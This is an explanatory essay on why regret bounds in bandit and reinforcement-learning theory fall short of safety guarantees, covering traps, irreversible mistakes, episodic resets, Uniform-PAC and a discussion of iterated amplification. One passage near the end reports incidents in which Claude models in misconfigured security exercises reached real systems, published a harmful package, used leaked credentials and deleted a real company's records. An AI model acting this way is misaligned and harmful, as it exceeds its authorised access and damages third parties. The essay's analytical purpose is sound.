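# Misreading regret guarantees as safety guarantees

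## What a regret bound states

In machine learning, an agent that must learn by trial which actions bring high reward collects less reward than one that knew from the start. Its regret is the difference between the two totals. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how large this difference can be. Theorists have proved such bounds for many learning algorithms. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have proposed regret bounds as the mathematical form that a guarantee of good behaviour should take.

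A regret bound limits how much reward is lost. This is usually weaker than a guarantee that nothing terrible will happen, although it can sound like one. How much weaker depends more on the theorem's definitions and assumptions than on its main formula.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting for regret is the multi-armed bandit. In every round the agent picks one of $K$ actions and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on the actions or rewards available later. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where a doctor wants to learn which treatment works without giving too many patients the worse one. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird does not know. If the bird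 always steps on the lever with the best record so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying all three, it gets seeds less often than it could.

A bandit is stochastic when each action has its own fixed distribution of rewards, as with the levers. Theorists also study adversarial bandits, in which an opponent may change the rewards every round.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, an action can affect later rounds. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a brewing company, whose ingredient orders today affect what beer it can brew later. In each round, the agent sees the current state and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Some MDPs contain traps, which are states that permanently lower the reward the agent can earn. A bandit has no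 traps because every round starts afresh.

### The formula

For a stochastic bandit, write $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best action and $X_t$ for the reward the agent receives in round $t$. Its regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t .$$

The first term is what a reference policy, the comparator, would earn on average by playing the best action in every round. The second is what the agent collected, which depends on luck, so theorists often work with the average $\mathbb{E}[R_T]$. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that this average is never negative, and that it is zero only for an agent that plays a best action in every round with certainty. They also split it up by action:

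$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)],$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much less action $i$ pays on average than the best action, and $N_i(T)$ is how often the agent plays it. Expected regret in a bandit is therefore a kind of bill, with a price for each inferior action and a count of how many times the agent bought it.

If an agent has $K = 10$ actions, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, a typical regret bound is of order $\sqrt{KT} = \sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}$, or about 3,162. This bound averages about 0.003 per round. Actual theorems multiply it by a constant and sometimes by a logarithm, omitted here for simplicity.

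This is a strong statement about performance. Suppose one action gives an average reward of 0.6 and the other nine give 0.5. Over a million rounds, an agent that chose at random would have an expected regret of 90,000. An agent whose expected regret is at most 3,162 would collect at least 596,838 on average, compared with 600,000 for always choosing the best action.

### Why theorists measure regret

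No algorithm can guarantee a high reward in every environment. If all ten actions pay 0.01 on average, even the best agent averages 0.01. Even when high rewards are available, a policy that is ideal in one environment can do badly in another. Always playing the first action, for example, is ideal only where that action is best. Measuring reward relative to what the comparator would have earned gives a target that one algorithm can meet across a whole class of environments.

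Because regret measures the difference between the agent's performance and a comparator's, low regret means a good outcome only where the comparator does well. If every available action leads to ruin, an agent that ends in ruin has zero regret.

The term "no-regret" describes an algorithm whose regret is sublinear, meaning that $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The total regret can still grow forever. With a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, running four times as many rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret. As Panda and Agrawal (2026) recount in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any reasonable bandit algorithm must have expected regret that grows at least like $\log T$, so a "no-regret" learner keeps making mistakes indefinitely, though more and more rarely.

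### The five parts of a regret theorem

Every regret theorem fixes a comparator, a reward, a model class, a horizon and a kind of average. Two theorems with the same formula for the bound can differ in all five.

The comparator can be weaker than the best conceivable policy. In an adversarial bandit it is usually the best single action, played in every round, because no agent could hope to match the best sequence of choices against an opponent. In a stochastic bandit it can be either the action with the highest expected reward or the action with the highest total reward in that particular run, which no agent could have identified beforehand. Both *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) favour the first for stochastic problems and call the result pseudo-regret. This is the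 same quantity as the expected regret defined above, and the conflicting names often cause confusion.

Suppose all ten actions are fair coins that pay 0 or 1, and all ten are flipped in every round. Every choice is equally good, so the agent's expected regret against the highest average is zero. Over a million rounds, though, the coin that happens to pay the most will pay about 770 more than its expected 500,000, so the agent's expected regret against that coin is about 770. This is why bounds on regret against the highest average can grow as slowly as $\log T$, while nobody can in general prove a bound better than order $\sqrt{T}$ against the action that paid the most.

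Regret measures only what the reward function includes, so if the function leaves out some kind of harm, the agent can do that harm in every round without increasing its regret. Engineers often cannot write down the reward they want, so they train a model of it from data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that such a model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimising the policy shifts the agent into situations that the data represented poorly. According to the same paper, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. However, an error that counts as low on an ordinary test may not be low enough.

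The model class is the set of environments the proof covers, for example all stochastic bandits with ten actions and rewards between 0 and 1. A narrow class builds in prior knowledge about the environment, which allows stronger bounds. A problem is realizable when the true environment belongs to the class, and most regret theorems assume realizability.

The horizon $T$ is the number of rounds over which the theorem sums regret. Some papers use an infinite horizon instead and multiply a reward's weight by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each round of delay. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this approach and defines a class of environments as learnable if a single family of policies brings expected regret to zero in each of them as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A factor of 0.999999 corresponds to an effective lifespan of about a million rounds,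 so letting $\gamma$ approach 1 plays the same role as letting $T$ grow.

The main theorem on MDPs in Lattimore and Szepesvári is good practice in finding the parts. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a policy for which

$$P\left(R_T \ge C D S \sqrt{A T \log(TSA/\delta)}\right) \le \delta ,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The comparator here is $T$ times the best long-run average reward that any policy can achieve. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the reward function in advance; it has to learn only how actions change the state. The model class sits inside the letter $D$, the diameter, which is the expected number of rounds that the quickest route takes between two states, for the worst pair of states. The bound means something only when $D$ is finite, and a finite diameter excludes traps. The horizon may be any $T$. The symbol $\delta$ gives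 away the kind of average: the theorem covers individual runs, apart from a fraction of at most $\delta$.

With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of ten, $\delta = 0.01$ and the constant set to 1, the bound on regret after a million rounds is about 1.5 million. Even an agent that earned nothing would have a regret of at most one million, so the bound rules nothing out. It falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 2.4 million rounds.

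### Three kinds of average

The fifth part takes one of three common forms. Below, $\nu$ is an environment, $B$ is the bound, and $Q$ is a prior, meaning the weights given to the possible environments before any data arrive.

| Form | What the theorem states | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | $\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_T] \le B$ for every $\nu$ in the model class | The randomness of the agent and of one fixed environment |
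| High-probability bound | $P_\nu(R_T > B_\delta) \le \delta$ for every $\nu$ in the model class | No averaging of regret; it limits the share of runs above $B_\delta$ |
| Bayesian regret | $\sum_\nu Q(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_T] \le B$ | The same randomness, and then the environments, weighted by the prior |

Suppose we run the agent ten thousand times in the same environment and list the regret of each run. Expected regret is the mean of that list in the long run. Panda and Agrawal call it only a coarse summary of how an algorithm behaves, since very different lists can have the same mean. A high-probability bound with $\delta = 0.01$ means that, on average, no more than 100 of the ten thousand entries exceed $B_\delta$, but it doesn't limit how far they exceed it. For Bayesian regret, each run uses a new environment drawn from the prior, so the mean combines results from environments that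 are easy for the agent with results from hard ones.

For bandits, the first two forms look similar even though they guarantee different things. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (2017) quotes standard results of order $\sqrt{KT \log K}$ for expected regret, and of order $\sqrt{KT \log(K/\rho)}$ for regret in all but a fraction $\rho$ of runs. With ten actions and a million rounds, and again without constants, the first is about 4,800. The second is about 8,300 if one run in a hundred may exceed it, and about 12,700 if only one in a million may. A bound that covers nearly all runs is therefore not much larger here, provided that someone has designed the algorithm for it and proved the stronger theorem.

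Getting from a high-probability bound to an expected one is easy. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed $T$ even in the runs that break the bound, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le B_\delta + \delta T .$$

Setting $\delta = 1/T$ turns the MDP theorem above into a bound on expected regret and adds only 1 to the bound. Going the other way, from a bound on the mean of the list to a bound on its worst entries, weakens the guarantee far more.

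### What a safety guarantee would have to state

To compare a regret bound with a promise of safety, both need to be statements of the same precision. Call a harm a catastrophe if no later good performance can make up for it. A safety guarantee is then a limit on the probability of catastrophe during learning and deployment:

$$P_\nu(\text{a catastrophe occurs in any of the rounds } 1, \dots, T) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \nu \text{ in the model class.}$$

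The definition includes learning because an agent that learns by acting makes its early mistakes in the same world as its later ones. It includes deployment because good behaviour in training is of little use if a catastrophe follows. Like a regret theorem, a safety guarantee has a model class and a horizon, and a reader can question both. But it limits the probability of an event, while a regret theorem limits a sum. The $\varepsilon$ in a safety guarantee also differs from the $\delta$ in a high-probability regret bound. $\delta$ is the chance that total regret exceeds some figure, and a run can stay below that figure and still contain a catastrophe.

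*“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible* records an exchange about iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems with the help of people who break questions into simpler pieces. One participant objects that if total regret so far is 1,000 below the provable bound, the model could answer the next 1,000 questions incorrectly and still satisfy it. The other concedes that a bad result could come 1,000 times in a row, but replies that the bound guarantees the system does nearly as well on average as any model in the comparison class, on any sequence of queries. Both are right about the theorem, but a guarantee about average performance is much less useful when a single wrong answer is catastrophic than when wrong answers do little harm and the system can repeat the task.

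### Questions to put to a theorem

1. How much total loss does the bound leave room for, and would a catastrophe fit inside it?
2. Does the theorem assume that the agent can undo its mistakes?
3. Does the bound limit only the average run, or the bad runs as well?
4. If the bound is Bayesian, what does it imply for the one environment the agent is really in?
5. What is left of the promise if that environment lies outside the model class?
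6. If a theorem does limit the chance of catastrophe, what does it assume in exchange, for instance about a mentor whom the agent can ask which action to take?
7. When someone cites a theorem in support of a claim about AI alignment, does the claim stay within what the answers to the first six questions allow?

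## Work out how much loss the bound leaves room for

Theorists often state a regret bound as a rate, such as "of order $\sqrt{KT}$". The rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much loss the bound allows, because it leaves out a constant. You can calculate the allowed loss by taking the constant from the full statement of the theorem and putting in the values of $K$ and $T$. Dividing the result by the most the agent can lose in a single round gives the number of worst possible rounds the agent can go through without exceeding the bound.

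In the example with ten actions and a million rounds, the bound was about 3,162 with the constant set to 1. The agent can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound allows the maximum loss in about 3,162 rounds. If the best action's average reward is only 0.6, each round with no reward adds 0.6 to the regret, and the same bound allows about 5,270 such rounds. A larger constant allows more loss. For example, one standard bound for adversarial bandits, $2\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, is about 9,597 here, which allows the maximum loss in about three times as many rounds.

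### Early and late losses

A regret bound limits the agent's total loss but not when the loss occurs. Suppose that one of ten levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give nothing. Over a million rounds, one policy pulls a worthless lever for the first 3,162 rounds and the good lever from then on. Another pulls the good lever for the first 996,838 rounds and a worthless one for the last 3,162. Both policies collect 996,838 and have a regret of 3,162. Someone who tested the second policy for 900,000 rounds would see no mistakes.

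These two policies do well only where that particular lever is the good one, but a similar construction works in every stochastic bandit. If an algorithm's regret is at most 3,162 in all of them, we can choose 3,162 rounds in advance, let the agent do anything in those rounds, and run the algorithm in the rest, ignoring the chosen ones. Each chosen round adds at most 1 to the regret, so the total is at most about 6,325, which is still of order $\sqrt{KT}$. A bound stated only as a rate is therefore compatible with thousands of rounds of arbitrary behaviour, at any times we choose.

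How much loss the theorem allows depends on whether it covers one horizon or all of them. A fixed-horizon bound limits regret only at round $T$, so both lever policies satisfy it. A bound that is valid at every time limits regret to $\sqrt{Kt}$ after every round $t$. An agent that loses every round from the start has regret $t$ after $t$ rounds, and with ten actions $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{10t}$ as soon as $t$ is greater than 10. The longest possible losing streak at the start therefore shrinks from 3,162 rounds to ten. The late policy still satisfies this bound, because its regret reaches 3,162 only at the end. The bound also keeps growing. By round four million it is about 6,325, which leaves room for a second streak as long as the first.

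A designer can make a fixed-horizon algorithm work for any number of rounds by restarting it with a horizon of 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. This multiplies a $\sqrt{KT}$ bound by at most about 3.4, which a theorist would consider small. But every restart erases what the agent has learned. A million rounds contain sixteen periods long enough to try all ten levers. If the algorithm starts each period by trying every lever, one that was disastrous in the first of these periods gets at least fifteen more tries.

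Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, make the same distinction for high-probability bounds. The weaker kind allows a fraction $\delta$ of runs to exceed the limit at round 1,000 and a different set of runs, equally large, to exceed it at round 2,000, so the share that exceeds it at some round can be much larger than $\delta$. Under the stronger kind, which they call uniform, all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs stay within the limit at every round.

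### Why standard algorithms lose early

Real algorithms don't waste rounds on purpose, but they do have to find out which actions are bad.

Upper-confidence-bound methods score each action by adding an uncertainty bonus to its average reward so far, then play the action with the highest score. A common bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the current round and $n$ is how often the agent has tried the action. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the agent tries all ten actions in the first ten rounds. After that, it keeps returning to an inferior action until the bonus falls to roughly the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. If the inferior action always gives a reward of 0 and the best always gives 1, this takes about $2\ln t$ tries, or 14 by round 1,000 and 28 by round one million. About half of the losses in a million-round run therefore fall in the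 first 1,000 rounds. The other half are spread thinly over the remaining rounds, and more would follow if the run continued.

An explore-then-commit agent tries each action $m$ times and then sticks with the one that has the best average. A designer who doesn't know the gaps between ten actions might choose an $m$ of about 2,150 for a million rounds, ignoring logarithms. The trials then take about 21,500 rounds and estimate each action's average reward to within about 0.02, so the agent could lose another 21,500 or so over the rest of the run by committing to a slightly inferior action. Increasing $m$ reduces this later loss but lengthens the trial period. The resulting bound grows like $T^{2/3}$, faster than $\sqrt{T}$, and the agent tries every action 2,150 times even if the first trial was a disaster.

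Dann and colleagues show that an algorithm with sublinear expected regret cannot fix this by permanently dropping an action once it looks bad enough. Suppose one lever pays out with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ and a second with probability $1/2$, and an algorithm stops trying the second lever after a limited number of tries. Now take another bandit in which the second lever is better, paying out with probability $1/2+2\varepsilon$. There is some chance that its first tries look just as poor as before. The algorithm then stops trying it and loses $\varepsilon$ in every later round, so its expected regret grows in proportion to $T$. An algorithm with sublinear expected regret in every such bandit must therefore try each lever infinitely often.

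In a medical trial, this means continuing to give some patients the treatment that looks worst, less and less often but without ever stopping. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works, and that nobody wants a surgical robot to learn this way.

### What rewards between 0 and 1 hide

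Most theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1. This looks like harmless bookkeeping, since one can divide any bounded reward by its range. But suppose that an ordinary round is worth at most 1 and that one mistake can cost as much as $M$ ordinary rounds. Dividing by $M$ brings the rewards into the required range, and multiplying by $M$ afterwards turns the bound back into ordinary units:

$$R_T \le M\sqrt{KT}.$$

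| Cost of the worst mistake, in ordinary rounds | Permitted loss over a million rounds, in ordinary rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,162 |
| 10 | 31,623 |
| 100 | 316,228 |
| 316 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,162,278 |

When $M$ is about 316, the bound permits a loss equal to all the ordinary reward at stake, so it would hold even if the agent earned nothing in any round. In general, this happens at $M=\sqrt{T/K}$. A longer horizon helps slowly, because $T$ has to exceed $M^2K$. For a mistake that loses as much reward as a million ordinary rounds offer, $T$ has to exceed ten trillion rounds, which would take over 300,000 years at one round per second.

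Even then, the bound allows the agent to make the worst mistake 3,162 times in every row of the table, whatever that mistake is. To rule out even one such mistake, the permitted loss would have to be below $M$, which would require $\sqrt{KT}$ to be less than 1, and no choice of $K$ and $T$ achieves this. Ruling it out requires a different kind of bound, such as the subconstant regret that Plaut and colleagues aim for.

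A designer could instead cap the losses, so that anything worse than a wasted round counts as a wasted round. The bound then stays at 3,162, but a pill that ruins a patient's health gets the same reward of 0 as a pill that does nothing, so regret no longer measures the difference between them.

With a moderate value of $M$, the best action can still be one that causes accidents. Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 0.6, while a risky one gives 1 except for one pull in 10,000, which causes an accident. If the designer counts the accident as a loss of 300 ordinary rounds, the risky lever averages about 0.97, so an agent with zero regret pulls it every time and causes about 100 accidents in a million rounds. The safe lever becomes better only when the accident counts as a loss of about 4,000 rounds. The bound then permits a loss of over 12 million and is uninformative until the run is longer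 than 160 million rounds. Over a million rounds, then, no value of $M$ both makes the safe lever the comparator and keeps the bound informative.

### Counting mistakes as well as adding them up

Because regret is a sum, a few severe mistakes can add up to the same regret as many slight ones. Dann and colleagues give the example of choosing drug treatments, where a doctor would want to tell rare severe complications from frequent mild side effects. They study agents that act in episodes that each start afresh. The gap $\Delta_k$ is how much less the agent's policy in episode $k$ earns on average than the best policy, and $N_\varepsilon$ is the number of episodes in which $\Delta_k$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of a mistake, not a probability.

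If total regret over a fixed horizon is at most $B$, then $N_\varepsilon$, the number of mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$, is at most $B/\varepsilon$. But $B$ grows with the horizon, and so does the number of mistakes it allows. Suppose an agent incurs the maximum regret of 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and none in any other round. Its total regret is 7 after a million rounds and grows like $\log T$, but it never stops making severe mistakes. Dann and colleagues prove more generally that for any bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies it in some environment and still makes infinitely many mistakes.

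The older PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance and limits $N_\varepsilon$ in all but a fraction $\delta$ of runs. It has a different gap, since an agent can meet it while losing $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode forever. Many PAC algorithms do this because they stop learning once their policy is good enough.

Dann and colleagues propose a criterion that covers every size of mistake at once. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if

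$$P\left(\text{there is an } \varepsilon>0 \text{ with } N_\varepsilon > F(1/\varepsilon,\log(1/\delta))\right)\le\delta,$$

where $F$ is a polynomial that also depends on the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode. For a bandit with ten actions, a natural version of $F$ is $K/\varepsilon^2$, again without constants and logarithms. The table compares it with what the regret bound allows.

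| Size of mistake | Regret bound, first million rounds | Regret bound, first 100 million rounds | Uniform-PAC, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 6,325 | 63,246 | 40 |
| Above 0.1 | 31,623 | 316,228 | 1,000 |
| Above 0.01 | 316,228 | 3,162,278 | 100,000 |

For a polynomial of this form, Uniform-PAC also implies a high-probability regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ that holds at every time. It also implies that the agent's policy converges to the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$, which neither a regret bound nor a PAC bound guarantees.

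The paper's algorithm, UBEV, meets the criterion by changing the bonus for uncertainty. In earlier methods the bonus contains the logarithm of the time elapsed, so it grows while the agent leaves an action alone, and eventually the agent tries that action again. UBEV's bonus shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/n}$, where $n$ counts only the times the agent has tried that action in that state. The bonus doesn't change while the agent does something else, so an action the agent has stopped choosing can remain unchosen. In a small comparison on randomly generated problems, UBEV also learned faster than a version that differed essentially only in its bonus.

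The two-lever argument above implies that no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ with sublinear expected regret in every bandit. The Uniform-PAC criterion leaves out at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs, and in those runs the agent may abandon a good action by bad luck and never return to it.

A finite number of mistakes can also be very large. With ten states, ten actions and episodes of ten steps, where the loss per episode is at most 10, UBEV's guarantee allows about ten million episodes with a loss greater than 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Uniform-PAC is a better guarantee than a regret bound for anyone who cares about severe mistakes, but it still allows a first severe mistake.

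### Regret left over after training

AI developers usually train a system and then deploy it, which raises the question of how much of the budget is left at deployment. The earlier objection about 1,000 wrong answers in a row comes from a discussion of this question in the comments on *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu's July 2018 post explaining Christiano's iterated amplification. That plan alternates between two steps. Amplification gets more out of a trusted AI system by giving it more time or having many copies work together. Distillation then trains a new system that is stronger than the original but much weaker than the amplified version, so the amplified version can check its work.

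One of these checks is to have the amplified system search for inputs on which the new system would behave malignly. Christiano wanted an online guarantee, meaning one that holds for any sequence of problems, because the problems would shift over time. A commenter asked whether such a guarantee makes a system immune to changes in its inputs, since the bound assumes nothing about them. Christiano replied that the guarantee only covers average performance over a long sequence of trials. A system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily poorly until it learns from corrective data, and it generally can't do that after a catastrophe.

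The commenter then did some arithmetic with the bound $2\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. If training had already used up all the loss the bound allows, the system could afterwards lose only about $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round, whatever happened to its inputs. With ten actions and a million rounds of training, this comes to 48 lost rounds in the next 10,000, if the bound holds at every time. Christiano accepted the reasoning but considered the premise extremely infeasible, because trainers would need to know the exact regret bound and find every mistake the model could make.

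A system uses up its permitted loss only by making mistakes, so one that does well in training has most of that loss left. If it has lost 597 of a permitted 9,597 rounds, the theorem still allows it to lose another 9,000 after deployment. Those losses need not happen, since the bound limits total loss but doesn't predict it. A good training record may be evidence that the system will go on behaving well, but that evidence doesn't come from the theorem. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the practical version of this problem, in which a model does well on its training loss and then acts unsafely when its inputs shift.

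Christiano answered that he needed only good average performance. He wanted to break testing a model into subtasks that are "not too hard", which roughly means that the system has a regret bound against some model that solves them well on average. If the tester fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests fail, which is different from the tested model failing catastrophically on 10% of its inputs. As for 1,000 wrong answers in a row, he replied that one can run the test 1,001 times, which probably still takes a tiny fraction of the training time.

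This reply holds up for testing. Suppose the tester has used none of its permitted loss of 9,597 during a million rounds, and that the comparator would pass every test. Fewer than 9,700 repetitions, about 1% of the training time, then guarantee at least one success, even allowing for the bound's growth in the meantime. The failures don't have to be independent, because the bound covers any sequence, including one in which the tester makes the same mistake thousands of times in a row. Christiano added that developers could freeze a model that seemed acceptable and keep testing it for much longer.

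Incomplete feedback makes the bound larger. Christiano noted that a system can learn from a random sample of its decisions, but that the bound on total regret is then the sample's bound divided by the fraction sampled. If someone checks 1% of a million decisions, the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound for the 10,000 checked decisions is about 316, so the bound for all million is about 31,600, ten times the bound with full feedback.

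The commenter's last worry was about systems that need people to train them. Losses that the regret bound allows but that haven't yet happened could come at any time after deployment, when human feedback might be far too slow to keep up with the AI. Developers would then have to fall behind competitors or continue without enough oversight. Christiano agreed that the remaining losses could come after deployment. He said this is true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned one can get its new training data from the world itself. He thought it more likely than not that, if iterated amplification worked at all, people would have to answer only small, simple queries, or none. Otherwise, he wasn't sure that anything formal was possible.

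Repetition works here because a developer can repeat a failed test before anyone relies on the result. The same argument doesn't cover what the system does once deployed, when the first failure may be catastrophic. Christiano treated that as a separate problem. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he hoped for models that keep an extremely wide margin around irreversible actions and never fail catastrophically, and he did not expect a bound on average performance to produce such models.

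### When losses are small and recoverable

A news site picks one of ten headlines for each of a million visitors, and the wrong headline loses it at most one click. The bound of 3,162 means the site loses, on average, at most about 0.3% of its possible clicks compared with always showing the best headline. The site can know this in advance, without knowing how popular any headline is. If the worst mistake loses five clicks, the permitted loss is about 15,800, still under 2%.

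The weaknesses described above matter little in this case. The site loses the same number of clicks whether a losing streak comes in the first hour or the last, and since it can tolerate the total loss, it doesn't need to know when the losses will fall. Occasionally retrying an unpopular headline does no lasting damage either. Christiano's later argument about low-stakes alignment relies on a similar condition, that no small number of decisions can do much harm. The calculation also assumes, correctly for this site, that a visitor who ignores one headline does not make the next visitor less likely to click.

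## Check whether the theorem assumes that mistakes can be undone

If the news site shows a bad headline, it loses one click, and the next visitor is unaffected. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can also change how much reward the agent can get later, sometimes permanently. Every regret theorem for MDPs has to handle permanent changes somehow, and most use an assumption that either rules them out or excludes them from the regret calculation.

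### What counts as a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) says that an action enters a trap if it lowers the best long-run average reward the agent can still achieve. Suppose an agent breaks a machine and the repair takes 1,000 rounds. This is not a trap, because the average over a long enough run hardly changes. If the machine runs 1% slower forever after the repair, then breaking it does enter a trap, and the slowdown loses about 10,000 rounds' worth of output over a million rounds.

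A trap in this sense need not be a catastrophe, since the owner may be able to live with a slightly slower machine. A delivery robot that injures a pedestrian has caused a catastrophe, but it isn't in a trap if it can collect as much reward the next day as it did before, which it may be able to do. But traps make low regret hard to guarantee, because the loss keeps growing in proportion to the horizon.

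### Two environments that no algorithm can handle

Kosoy gives an example with two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The agent starts in state $s_1$. In the first environment, action $a$ pays 1 and leaves the agent in $s_1$, while action $b$ takes it to $s_2$, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment is the same except that $a$ and $b$ have swapped roles. No algorithm has sublinear regret in both:

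1. Before the first round the agent has seen nothing that could tell the two environments apart. Its probability of starting with $b$ is therefore the same in both. Call it $p$.
2. In the first environment, starting with $b$ means earning nothing in all $T$ rounds, while the best policy earns $T$. The expected regret there is at least $pT$.
3. In the second environment, starting with $a$ has the same effect, so the expected regret is at least $(1-p)T$.
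4. The two figures add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more.

Over a million rounds, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action has an expected regret of 500,000 in each environment. An agent that always starts with $a$ has zero regret in one environment and a million in the other. After one round the agent knows for certain which environment it is in, but by then it may be too late to use the knowledge. Choosing a different $p$ for each horizon doesn't help, because the expected regrets in the two environments still add up to $T$.

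In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call their version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. They point out that if the agent never tries an action, it might miss paradise, but trying it could lead to disaster.

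Caution doesn't solve this. Suppose there is a third action that pays 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that takes this action in every round has a regret of 500,000 after a million rounds. The agent that tosses a coin between the other two actions has the same expected regret, even though it ends in ruin half the time and the cautious agent never comes to harm.

The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know where the trap is. In either environment alone, some policy has zero regret. A theorem can therefore allow traps if its model class leaves out one of the two environments, or if the agent can learn about the trap without entering it. The agent might learn from a mentor, for example, as in the theorems that Kosoy and Plaut and colleagues prove. Most theorems avoid the difficulty in other ways.

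### Assuming that the agent can always get back

Many theorems assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner introduced the diameter $D$ to measure how long it can take to get from one state to another. They explain that $D$ appears in their regret bound because an agent that explores may end up in a bad part of the environment and need about $D$ rounds to get back to a good part. A single mistake can therefore add about $D$ to the regret.

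An environment can meet this assumption and still contain something very close to a trap. Suppose that in each round the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping from $s_2$. The environment is then communicating, with a diameter of about a million, so the theorem applies. Its regret bound is of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, with two states and two actions the bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about eight trillion rounds, or 250,000 years at one round per second. Auer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in every environment with a given diameter, so a better algorithm can reduce the dependence on $D$ but can't remove it.

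Whether an environment is communicating also depends on what the designer counts as a state. A household robot can get from any state to any other if its state is just its position in the flat, but not if the state also includes whether the vase on the table is in one piece, because the robot can't undo breaking it. A designer can therefore easily make the model satisfy the assumption by leaving out whatever the agent could permanently damage.

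### Assuming that someone resets the agent

In episodic learning, the agent returns to a starting state after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose we divide the million rounds into 10,000 episodes of 100 rounds each. In Kosoy's two environments, the agent can then try an action at random in the first episode and know which action to take from the second episode on. The resets reduce the worst possible regret from a million to 100. The Uniform-PAC guarantee for the algorithm UBEV relies on the same kind of reset.

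Assuming that mistakes can be undone is natural for a board game or a simulator, but it means the theorem treats disasters during training as acceptable. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is fine in a simulated spaceship, but not in a real one or in surgery, where the algorithm would have to train if no simulation captures all the relevant details of the physical world.

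Testers can be wrong about whether resetting a test undoes everything. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened in exercises, built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As is standard in such exercises, they ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models.

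In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the main public source of add-on code for Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records, which restarting the exercise would not restore.

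Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. It also blames the models, which tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. An episodic regret theorem applied to these exercises would have relied on the isolation that failed, although the exercises did not involve any regret theorem.

### Measuring regret from wherever the agent has ended up

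A theorem can also allow traps and leave most of their cost out of the regret. Normally, the comparator starts where the agent started and follows its own path. Some definitions instead move the comparator to the agent's current state and ask how much better it would do from there. If episode $k$ begins in state $s_k$, the regret is then

$$\sum_{k} \left[ V^*(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k) \right],$$

where $V^*(s_k)$ is the most that any policy can expect to earn in that episode, and $V^{\pi_k}(s_k)$ is what the agent's policy can expect to earn. When someone resets the agent after each episode, this formula does no harm, because the agent's past mistakes have no influence on $s_k$. Without resets, the agent's own past actions determine where each episode begins.

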